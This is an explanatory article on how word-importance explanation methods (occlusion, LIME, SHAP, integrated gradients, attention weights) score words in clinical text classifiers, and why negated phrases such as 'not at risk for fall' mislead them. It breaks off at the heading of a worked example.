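# Word-importance explanations of text classifiers and negation in clinical notes

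## What is a local explanation, and why is negation a hard case for it?

A text classifier is a program that reads a document and assigns it a label or a score. Researchers have trained classifiers on doctors' and nurses' free-text notes to predict diagnoses, length of stay or accidents on the ward. Few users can follow how a modern classifier gets from a note to a prediction, so developers often add a word-importance explanation, which colours the words that counted most. Negated sentences cause trouble for these explanations. For example, if a note records that a patient is "not considered to be at risk for fall", the display might colour "at risk for fall" as evidence of fall risk.

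A nurse who reads only the coloured phrase understands the opposite of what a colleague wrote, and may start precautions that the patient does not need. If the nurse reads the whole sentence, the alert seems to be based on a mistake, and the nurse may dismiss it even if the classifier had sound evidence elsewhere in the note.

Text classifiers have been used to predict patient falls. *Predicting Inpatient Falls Using Natural Language Processing of Nursing Records* describes a classifier that used the text of Japanese nursing records and reached an AUC of 0.834, meaning it would rank a patient who fell above one who did not about 83% of the time. A larger model, in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, used the records of 932,102 patients. At one alert threshold, it flagged 4.9% of test patients and caught 67% of those who fell. Staff would have had to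 review an average of 6.3 flagged patients to find one who later fell. With roughly five false alarms for each true one, a nurse has good reason to look at the explanation.

### Scores for single words

An opaque classifier is a model that assigns a label or risk score and whose inner workings a user cannot read directly. The medical literature often calls it a "black box". Its inputs are called features, which might be age or blood pressure in a table of patient data. In a note, a feature is usually a token, which is a word or part of one.

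A global explanation describes how such a model behaves in general, for instance that unsteady gait tends to raise the predicted risk. A local explanation accounts for one prediction about one patient. Global explanations dominate in *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment*, a review of models that use data from body-worn sensors, but a nurse with an alert about one patient needs a local explanation.

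The usual local explanation for text is a feature attribution, which gives each word a signed importance score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list of real numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates the importance of the i-th token to the prediction. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are widely used methods for computing these scores.

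Suppose a classifier gives the film review "dull plot, superb acting" a 70% chance of being favourable. An attribution might assign +0.35 to "superb", −0.20 to "dull" and almost nothing to the other two words (the figures are invented). The sign shows whether a word pushed the prediction up or down, and the size shows how strongly. Both refer to a particular label, so "superb" would be negative if the words were scored as evidence for an unfavourable review.

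The sentences "the acting is superb" and "the acting is not superb" form a minimal pair, which is what linguists call two texts that differ in one element. A human reader takes "not superb" as one mild criticism, but the attribution has to score "not" and "superb" separately, although neither word has its effect without the other. This is an interaction, an effect of two or more words together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Sun notes that scores for individual tokens cannot capture interactions, and negation routinely produces them.

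*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two standards for judging such a list of numbers. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can meet either standard and fail the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

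*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) makes the same separation for medical text. It uses passages that experts picked out as grounds for a cancer diagnosis, assumes they are plausible because experts chose them, and tests their faithfulness separately. One test checks whether the classifier makes the same prediction from the passage alone as from the full report. Another checks whether the passage contains all the information relevant to the prediction.

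The two standards can conflict for the fall sentence. Colouring only "at risk for fall" looks absurd to a nurse, but it is faithful if the classifier ignored the "not". A display that coloured the whole negated phrase would look sensible while hiding this dangerous defect in the classifier.

### Negation cues and their scope

A negation has two parts, a cue and a scope. The cue is the word or phrase that negates, such as "denies" in "denies chest pain", "negative for" in "negative for falls" or "no evidence of" in "no evidence of intracranial bleeding". The scope is the words whose meaning the cue reverses, which in these examples are "chest pain", "falls" and "intracranial bleeding".

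A few common cues mark most negations. *Negated bio-events*, which surveys earlier counts, reports that four of them made up almost 93% of the negations in one set of 40 medical documents: "no" (49%), "denies" or "denied" (21%), "not" (13%) and "without" (10%). Negation is also frequent. More than a fifth of the disorders mentioned in the notes used in *FastContext* (2019) were negated, and between 25.5% and 34% of sentences contained a negation in the three Spanish collections in *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*. Doctors record what a patient does not have because it helps them rule out diagnoses, so a classifier that handles negation wrongly will misinterpret a good part of an ordinary note.

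Finding the scope is harder than finding the cue. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, had linguists mark both in more than 20,000 sentences from medical and biological texts. The linguists marked the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope, and counted the cue as part of the scope. Even with these rules, some sentences are ambiguous. "No primary impairment" of a function can mean that there is no impairment, or that there is one but it is not primary. The scope also depends on grammar. For a negated verb, it usually extends rightward to the end of the clause, but in a passive sentence it also includes the subject.

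An older and simpler approach uses word lists. ConText, a rule-based program that *ContextD* describes and adapts to Dutch, searches a sentence for trigger phrases before or after a medical finding. "No signs of" negates what follows it, and "is ruled out" negates what precedes it. The negation extends to the end or the beginning of the sentence unless a terminating word stops it. In "denies dizziness but fell yesterday", "but" has to be listed as a terminator, or the program will mark the fall as negated too.

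Patterson, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of a pragmatic natural language processing approach to identifying falls*, faced the reverse problem. Notes in their emergency department often had the form "Fell but denies striking head", where the negation cue comes after the fall and negates something else. Their program therefore acted only on cues that came before the word "fall". It found 95.8% of the visits that involved a fall, but it still counted "Negative for back pain, falls and neck pain" as a fall.

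In the sentence about the patient who is "not considered to be at risk for fall", the cue is "not" and its scope runs to the end of the sentence. Three words separate the cue from the phrase that matters, "at risk for fall". A display that colours only that phrase leaves the cue unmarked.

### Other contexts that change a mention

Negation is one of several ways a sentence can change what a medical term means for the patient. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) sorts mentions of medical terms into seven classes. A condition can be present ("has diabetes"), absent ("denies chest pain"), possible ("possible pneumonia"), conditional ("if febrile, start antibiotics") or hypothetical ("would need dialysis if"). It can also belong to a relative ("mother had breast cancer") or to the past ("former smoker"). A single sentence can mix several of these classes. In one of Stinard's examples, the patient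 denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high.

Uncertainty is easy to confuse with negation because the two are often expressed with the same words. Vincze and colleagues treat "cannot be excluded" as a marker of uncertainty, even though it contains "not". A radiologist who writes that a swollen gland cannot be excluded means that there may be one. A program that reversed the meaning of everything after "not" would misread the phrase.

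A risk concerns something that has not happened. Under the labelling rules for a 2010 research challenge, which *BRIDGE* (2025) reproduces, a problem that the patient may develop is hypothetical. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) applies that label even to general statements, such as one that people over 70 have a greater risk of cancer. Under rules like these, "at risk for fall" mentions a hypothetical fall, and "not at risk for fall" negates it. If each mention can have only one label, the second phrase must be labelled either "absent" or "hypothetical". The choice depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. The phrase directly denies fall risk, but its link to an actual fall is less direct because it denies only the risk of one.

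### "Fall" in real notes

The word "fall" is also ambiguous. Patterson and colleagues list errors involving a patient who "fell apart after her divorce", infections in "the fall 2016" and a frozen chicken that fell on a man's leg. Their program also missed a real fall because the doctor wrote only "FOOSH", an abbreviation for a fall on an outstretched hand.

In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish such cases. Their annotators, a junior doctor and a geriatrician, marked 14 kinds of harmful event in the discharge summaries of older patients in Scotland. They gave each event a label and, where needed, attributes that qualify it. The phrases below come from the annotation guidelines.

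| Phrase | Annotation | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Fall last night" | Falls, no qualifying attribute | A fall led to this admission |
| "She slipped but did not fall" | Falls + Negation | No fall happened |
| "minimise the risk of falls" | Falls + Implicit mention | A fall is possible; the phrase reports none |
| "falling sodium" | None | A blood value is dropping |
| "patient moved house last fall" | None | The word is a season |

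Attributes can combine in this scheme, so a statement that a patient is not at risk of falling could carry both "Negation" and "Implicit mention". Under the guidelines, annotators should also leave the negating word out of the marked text where possible and record the negation as an attribute. In "She slipped but did not fall", they mark only "fall" and use the attribute to record that the fall did not happen. A word-importance display might also highlight only "fall", but it has only the word's colour and no separate place to record the negation.

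Clinicians do not find it especially hard to agree on negation. Guellil and colleagues measured agreement between the two annotators on the test documents, using a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.781 for the events alone, 0.777 with negation added, and 0.701 with all the attributes. The annotators apparently disagreed more about doubt, history and implied mentions than about negation.

### Templates, copies and length

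Much of a clinical note is not ordinary prose. Guellil and colleagues give the example of a form with the heading "Type of Fall:" and nothing after it, so the word "fall" appears in the record of a patient who may never have fallen. They also had to allow for shorthand such as "#" for a fracture and "NAD" for "nothing abnormal discovered", which is a negation without a negating word. Patterson and colleagues had their program discard the past medical history, which often mentions earlier falls, and the "review of systems", where a fall may appear in a long list of denied symptoms with too little sentence structure to parse. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, note that many medical terms, such as "chronic kidney disease", are several words long, so scoring each word separately breaks them up.

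Clinical notes also contain a lot of copied text. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and 50.1% of all words met that test. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined notes by trainee doctors in an intensive care unit. Half of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctors had typed or dictated only 16%. When the researchers checked 173 of these notes against other records, 86% had at least one error in the copied text. One note included the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day.

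The sentence "Not considered to be at risk for fall" may itself be left over from before the patient's condition changed, and a classifier that predicts a high risk despite it may be right. Software that drafts notes from recorded conversations could reduce the copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less carried-over text in emergency notes written with such software, but the study did not check the notes' accuracy. Length may remain a problem, since clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* were still cutting drafts they found too wordy.

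The length of patient records limits what an explanation can show. In the study by Steinkamp and colleagues, the median record had 4,285 words and the mean was 16,826. Scoring every word of the median record would produce more than 4,000 numbers, which is more than a nurse has time to read during a shift. A practical display can therefore show only a few words, and "not" may be left out.

When a display colours "at risk for fall" in a sentence that denies the risk, the fault may lie in the classifier, the explanation method or the display. The classifier may have ignored "not" and raised its estimate because of the phrase, in which case the colour accurately shows the classifier's mistake. Or the classifier may have handled the negation correctly, but the method, which has to assign credit word by word, gave a positive score to words that did not raise the estimate in that sentence. The method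 may also have given "not" a strong negative score that the display left out because it had room only for words that count towards a fall.

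## How do the main methods compute an importance score for each word?

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP compare the classifier's output on the original text with its output on copies that have some words removed (perturbations). Gradient methods and attention highlighting use quantities from inside the classifier.

The examples below use the two-word film review "not superb" and invented probabilities. The classifier gives the full review a 20% chance of being favourable, "superb" alone 90%, "not" alone 40% and an empty text 50%. In the formulas, x is the text, n is the number of words in it, and f(x) is the classifier's output, such as the probability that a review is favourable.

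### Occlusion

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Removing "not" raises the output in the example from 20% to 90%, so "not" scores −0.7. Removing "superb" raises it from 20% to 40%, so "superb" scores −0.2. Both scores are negative because each word lowers the output when the other is present.

An early source of the method for text is *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). The review *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives its formula for the importance of d, which can be a word or a part of the network:

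I(d) = (1/|E|) · Σ [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] / S(e, c)

Here E is a collection of |E| texts, and the sum runs over each text e with its correct label c. S(e, c) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label, and S(e, c, ¬d) is the same quantity after setting d to zero. This average over many texts is a global explanation, while the difference for one text is a local one. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used the absolute value of the difference, which ranks words by influence but does not show whether they count for or against the label.

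Occlusion can miss evidence that appears more than once in a text. If a note mentions the same fall twice, removing either mention may not change the classifier's output, so both score close to zero. This is likely in clinical records because they contain copied text. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that even in ordinary text, deleting a single word only slightly reduced a classifier's accuracy.

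### LIME

LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the outputs. It fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. For a text, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the distinct words in the text.
2. Make N altered copies. For each copy z, draw at random how many words to remove, and then which ones. Record the result as a row z′ of ones (word kept) and zeros (word removed).
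3. Run the classifier on each copy to get f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model g that predicts f(z) from z′, using at most K words. Its coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the best surrogate:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

G is the set of simple models allowed, here the linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, and "argmin" means the model with the smallest total. In the text version, Ω(g) is infinite for a model with more than K words and zero otherwise. The other parts are:

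L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For text, D is the cosine distance between the original and the copy, which grows with the share of words removed. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy loses weight as that distance grows. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the program selects K words with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

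The "local" neighbourhood in LIME is wide. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives the default settings as 5,000 copies of the text and a kernel width of 0.25. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) writes the kernel with twice the square of this width in place of σ². With these settings, a copy has a weight of about 0.98 if it lacks a tenth of the words, 0.50 if it lacks half, and 0.02 if it lacks nine tenths. The average copy lacks about half of the words because the number to remove is random.

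The scores from a linear fit to the four versions of "not superb" depend on how each version is weighted. With equal weights, "not" gets −0.4 and "superb" gets +0.1. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach −0.7 and −0.2, the same as for occlusion. The choice of weights therefore determines whether "superb" appears as evidence for or against a favourable review.

Lopardo and colleagues also give a formula for the score that LIME approaches with many copies, a wide kernel and a weak penalty on large coefficients:

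βⱼ = 3 · E[f(X) | j kept] − (3/d) · Σₖ E[f(X) | k kept]

X is a random copy of the text, d is the number of distinct words, and E[f(X) | j kept] is the average output over copies that still contain word j. The score for word j is three times the difference between this average and the mean of these averages over all d words. In a long text, before any weighting, about a third of the copies that still contain "superb" no longer contain "not". The score for "superb" therefore mixes its effect in "not superb" with its effect in text without negation.

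Scores also depend on the unit of text being scored. The version of LIME that Lopardo and colleagues analyse removes every occurrence of a word together, so each distinct word gets one score for the whole text. If a clinical note contained both "fall last night" and "not at risk for fall", the two uses of "fall" would share a score. Ribeiro and colleagues open their paper with an illustration that treats "no fatigue" as a single piece of evidence against flu, but a version that scores single words has to score "no" and "fatigue" separately.

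The random copies also differ between runs, so the scores vary, though a larger N reduces this variation. A larger N does not help when a straight-line model cannot describe the classifier. For example, with equal weights, the fit for "not superb" predicts 35%, while the classifier gives 20%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring how well the model fits and showing the result to the user.

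### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the earnings are the classifier's output. If the words are added one at a time to an empty text, each in its original position, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders.

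"Not superb" has two orders. If "not" arrives first, it moves the output from 50% to 40%, and "superb" then moves it to 20%, for changes of −0.1 and −0.2. If "superb" arrives first, it moves the output from 50% to 90%, and "not" then moves it to 20%, for changes of +0.4 and −0.7. The averages are −0.4 for "not" and +0.1 for "superb". The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

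The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The first bracket is the probability that the words in S, and no others, come before word i in a random order, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i is added to S.

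The scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, the reference input that represents missing words. In the example, −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, the change from 50% to 20%. The occlusion scores add up to −0.9, so a reader cannot treat them as shares of the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values. They proved that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the properties they call local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the baseline output plus the scores equals the prediction. Missingness means that absent features score zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, its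 score does not fall.

The proof does not specify what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output given the words that remain, which for a note would mean averaging over other notes that contain the same words. Their practical approximations usually treat features as independent and replace the absent words without regard to the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, note that the two definitions generally agree only when features are independent. Words in a sentence are not independent, so the choice of definition can change every score.

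Calculating the scores exactly requires the classifier's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words, which is more than a million subsets for a 20-word sentence. Programs therefore sample some of the orders. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP, another approximation by Lundberg and Lee, uses LIME's linear fit with a different weight for each copy:

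π(z′) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z′|) · |z′| · (n − |z′|)]

|z′| is the number of words kept, and C(n, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many from n. The fit treats the full and empty texts as exact constraints, because their weights would be infinite. In a 20-word text, a copy with one word left has a weight of 0.05, as does a copy with one word missing, while a copy with ten words left has about one millionth. LIME's default kernel gives almost no weight to a copy with a single word left. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's own choice of weights does not produce Shapley values.

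Partition SHAP reduces computation by scoring groups of words. It arranges the words in a tree, usually with neighbouring words on the same branch. It then divides the credit between large groups, and divides each group's share among its parts. If "not" and "superb" are on one branch, they first get a joint score of −0.3. If a negation cue and the phrase it negates are on different branches, the program divides credit between larger groups before it scores either of them. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups instead, because scoring single words is slow on long texts and misses meaning that spans several words.

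### Masked text and the training data

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all run the classifier on text with words missing. For a classifier trained on complete notes, a sentence missing half its words may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the output for it may have little to do with how the classifier handles real notes. When the output changes after a word is removed, the cause may be the loss of the word's meaning or the oddness of the remaining text.

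Removing "denies" from "denies chest pain" leaves "chest pain", which a doctor might well write, but removing "to" and "at" from a longer sentence leaves a fragment. The resulting scores are hard to compare fairly, because the first reflects a change of meaning and the second may partly reflect broken grammar.

Developers can delete a word, replace it with a special mask token, set its numerical representation to zero or block the network from using it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares these options by measuring how accurate classifiers remain on the altered texts. With the language model BERT and sentences from film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when representations were set to zero than when words were replaced with the mask token. With a related model, RoBERTa, deleting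 words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking them. The paper recommends masking or blocking. Its preferred remedy is to also train the classifier on altered texts, which a hospital that has bought a finished product may be unable to do.

Another option is to have a language model fill the gap with a likely word. Pham and colleagues tested a method that uses BERT this way and found no evidence that it was better than leaving one word out. If BERT can easily predict the missing word, it puts the same word back and the classifier's output hardly changes, so the word scores near zero however much the classifier depends on it. This could happen to "risk" in "at risk for fall". More natural replacements did consistently improve LIME on several of the study's measures, perhaps because LIME removes many words at once.

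For a hate-speech classifier, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) compares mask tokens with replacements from a language model. The two methods gave different scores but the same overall trends. Masking was faster, but it works only for classifiers that have a mask token.

Lopardo and colleagues show mathematically why the replacement matters for LIME. In the simple network they study, a word scores close to zero if it contributes about as much as the token that replaces it. A low score for "not" could therefore mean that the classifier treats "not" much like the replacement token, and the word may still be important to the classification.

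### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of those numbers changes. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every number in every embedding, without removing any words. This requires access to the network's internal calculations, which a hospital may not have for a commercial product.

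Each word then has as many gradient values as its embedding has numbers, often several hundred, and the method has to pool them into one score. Lopardo and colleagues describe the usual options: the mean, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), and gradient times input. The last multiplies each gradient value by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

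aₜ = eₜ · ∇f(eₜ)

Here eₜ is the embedding of word t, and ∇f(eₜ) is the gradient of f with respect to that embedding. The two norms are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label.

The pooling rule can change the sign of a word's score. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) compared three rules on artificial clinical notes where they knew which words decided the label. Plain addition and gradient times input often gave the same word scores with opposite signs. For one of their networks, gradient times input recovered 50.2% of the deciding words, compared with 38.2% for the L2 norm and 33.5% for plain addition.

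All these scores describe only the effect of tiny changes to the actual text, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the function's whole rise from 0. Similarly, when a classifier is already almost certain that a note reports a fall, small changes may barely affect its output, so even the decisive words can have gradients near zero.

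Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output and xᵢ is one number in one word's embedding. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for xᵢ at each point between them. In practice, a program averages the gradients at a series of evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. The scores for all words should add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the text minus the output for the baseline. A large gap between the sum and this difference is a sign that the program needs more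 steps.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They concede that no real text matches this baseline, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In the comparison of masking methods, replacing words with zero embeddings was also what lowered BERT's accuracy so much. The points along the path are equally artificial, since no word corresponds to an embedding at 40% of its normal size. Integrated gradients therefore does not delete words, but it still depends on how the network responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

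Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the one with a straight path always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. Other parts of their argument for a unique method were weaker. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply four corrected sets of conditions. Each set singles out integrated gradients only within a given class of methods, and none determines the right baseline for a clinical note.

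### Attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different words. An attention layer gives each word t a weight:

αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √m) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √m)

The query q is a list of m numbers for the token that is gathering information, and the key kₜ is another such list for word t. The more closely q and kₜ match, the larger the weight. The weights are positive, and they add up to 1 because the sum in the denominator runs over all words u. The layer then multiplies each word's value vₜ, a third list of numbers, by its weight and adds the results.

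Classifiers based on BERT use a special token at the start of the text to gather information for the prediction. Attention highlighting usually displays that token's weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which often give high weights to different words, so the developer has to combine their weights. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging the weights across heads and taking the highest weight can give very different results. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, built such a display for intensive care admission notes. They joined word fragments back into whole words and coloured the 30% of words with the highest weights.

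The weights are never negative, so the colours cannot mark a word as evidence against the prediction. Researchers have also long disputed whether a high weight shows that a word mattered.

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention generally does not explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence, on tasks that included finding diabetes and distinguishing types of anaemia in hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, its ranking of words should resemble those from gradients and occlusion. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement with gradients was 0.38 to 0.47 on the medical tasks. It was 0.68 to 0.81 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer.

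They also changed the attention weights of trained networks without changing anything else. For one negative film review, the network originally put much of its attention on "waste". They moved the attention to "was" and got essentially the same prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can be the reason for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with gradients and occlusion but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, so replacing the weights one text at a time does not produce a network that would use them. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. To test the claim more fairly, they trained complete "adversary" networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. The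 adversaries succeeded on several tasks, including both medical ones, though their weights differed less from the originals than those in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that could not use a word's context. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct. For diabetes, the network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversary's and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original attention had learned something useful about the words. For anaemia, the original and adversarial weights did equally well, at 0.931 and 0.932. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of informative words in those notes, which made it hard for the adversary to find a very different set of weights.

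"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace) and "Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter) agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may provide a plausible explanation, but they also warn against treating it as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. A nurse who sees a word coloured for its high attention weight will probably assume that the word changed the risk score, but their experiments do not show that it did.

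Later work mostly supports this caution. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention only roughly predicted which parts of the input mattered and gradient-based rankings often did better. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeats the altered-weights experiment on clinical notes, where most predictions again stayed the same. That result is open to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about swapping weights.

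Lopardo and colleagues proved one reason why attention weights can differ from gradient and LIME scores in a network with one attention layer. Gradients and LIME both take account of the value vₜ and the final layer that turns it into a prediction, while attention weights leave them out. So a word can have a high attention weight but no effect on the prediction if the final layer cancels its value. The proof does not cover the many-layered networks now in use, where information has more routes from a word to the output.

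*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested negation by instructing language models not to use a certain word. When the pressure to use the word was high, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether the models obeyed or failed. These models generate text rather than classify notes, but the result shows that attention to a negation cue does not always indicate whether a model will act on it.

### The cost of scoring a long note

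The amount of computation depends on the length of the note for some methods and on the user's settings for others. The table is based on a record of 4,285 words, the median length in the study by Steinkamp and colleagues, assuming the classifier can process the whole record at once.

| Method | Computation for 4,285 words | Needs access to the network's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4,286 runs | No |
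| LIME, default settings | 5,000 runs | No |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁴²⁸⁵ runs, which is impossible | No |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 428,500 runs | No |
| Gradient or gradient times input | 1 run with a backward pass | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 runs with backward passes | Yes |
| Attention weights | 1 run | Yes |

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. The default of 5,000 copies may be too few for a long record. If a record contains 1,000 distinct words, LIME has only five copies for each score it must estimate, so the scores can vary a lot by chance.

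### Why the methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Lopardo and colleagues applied seven scoring rules to one text. All seven ranked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. The two attention rules ranked "popular" first. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5 (a correlation of 1 would mean the same order).

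Importance scores can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they depend on the baseline used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, because only that input differs from the baseline. The same happens with "not superb". Compared with an empty text, "superb" has a Shapley value of +0.1. Compared with the review "superb", the word is unchanged and scores 0, while "not" accounts for the entire drop of 0.7.

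Two well-founded methods can give different scores even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

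Other differences between the methods are harder to justify. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. For integrated gradients and two related methods, roughly 10% of the tokens ranked in the top four were punctuation marks. Nearly every sentence ended in a full stop, so punctuation could hardly have helped the classifier. The methods agreed more on phrases than on individual tokens, which suggests that they often find the right part of a sentence but choose different words within it. In a negated sentence, a method could therefore highlight a word next to "not" and miss "not" itself.

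*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested for such biases by training classifiers on random strings of words or punctuation with random labels, so that no position or token deserved more credit than another. The explanations still consistently favoured some over others. The plain gradient, for instance, strongly favoured the start of the text in some tests. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread. The same was true for types of token in four of the six.

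Explanations for ModernBERT, a recent version of BERT, were generally less biased towards particular positions than those for the older BERT, but more biased towards particular tokens. On real sentences about causes and effects, explanations for the older BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, even though the researchers had rotated the order to balance the evidence. An explanation that differs from the others therefore deserves some suspicion, but agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, because several methods can share a bias.

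Generative language models add another source of disagreement because they produce an answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that integrated gradients gives different maps for the same model, prompt and answer, depending on which output it explains and which inputs can receive credit. If such a model writes "the patient is frail" before it writes "high risk", much of the credit for "high risk" may go to its own earlier words. A reader would learn little from those scores about which words in the nurse's note led the model to call the patient frail.

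## What do the methods report for "not considered to be at risk for fall"?

The sentence "not considered to be at risk for fall" is short enough to score by hand. The example below uses two invented classifiers, one that ignores "not" and one that handles it correctly. Their formulas are so simple that readers can easily tell whether an odd score comes from the classifier or the method.

### Two invented classifiers

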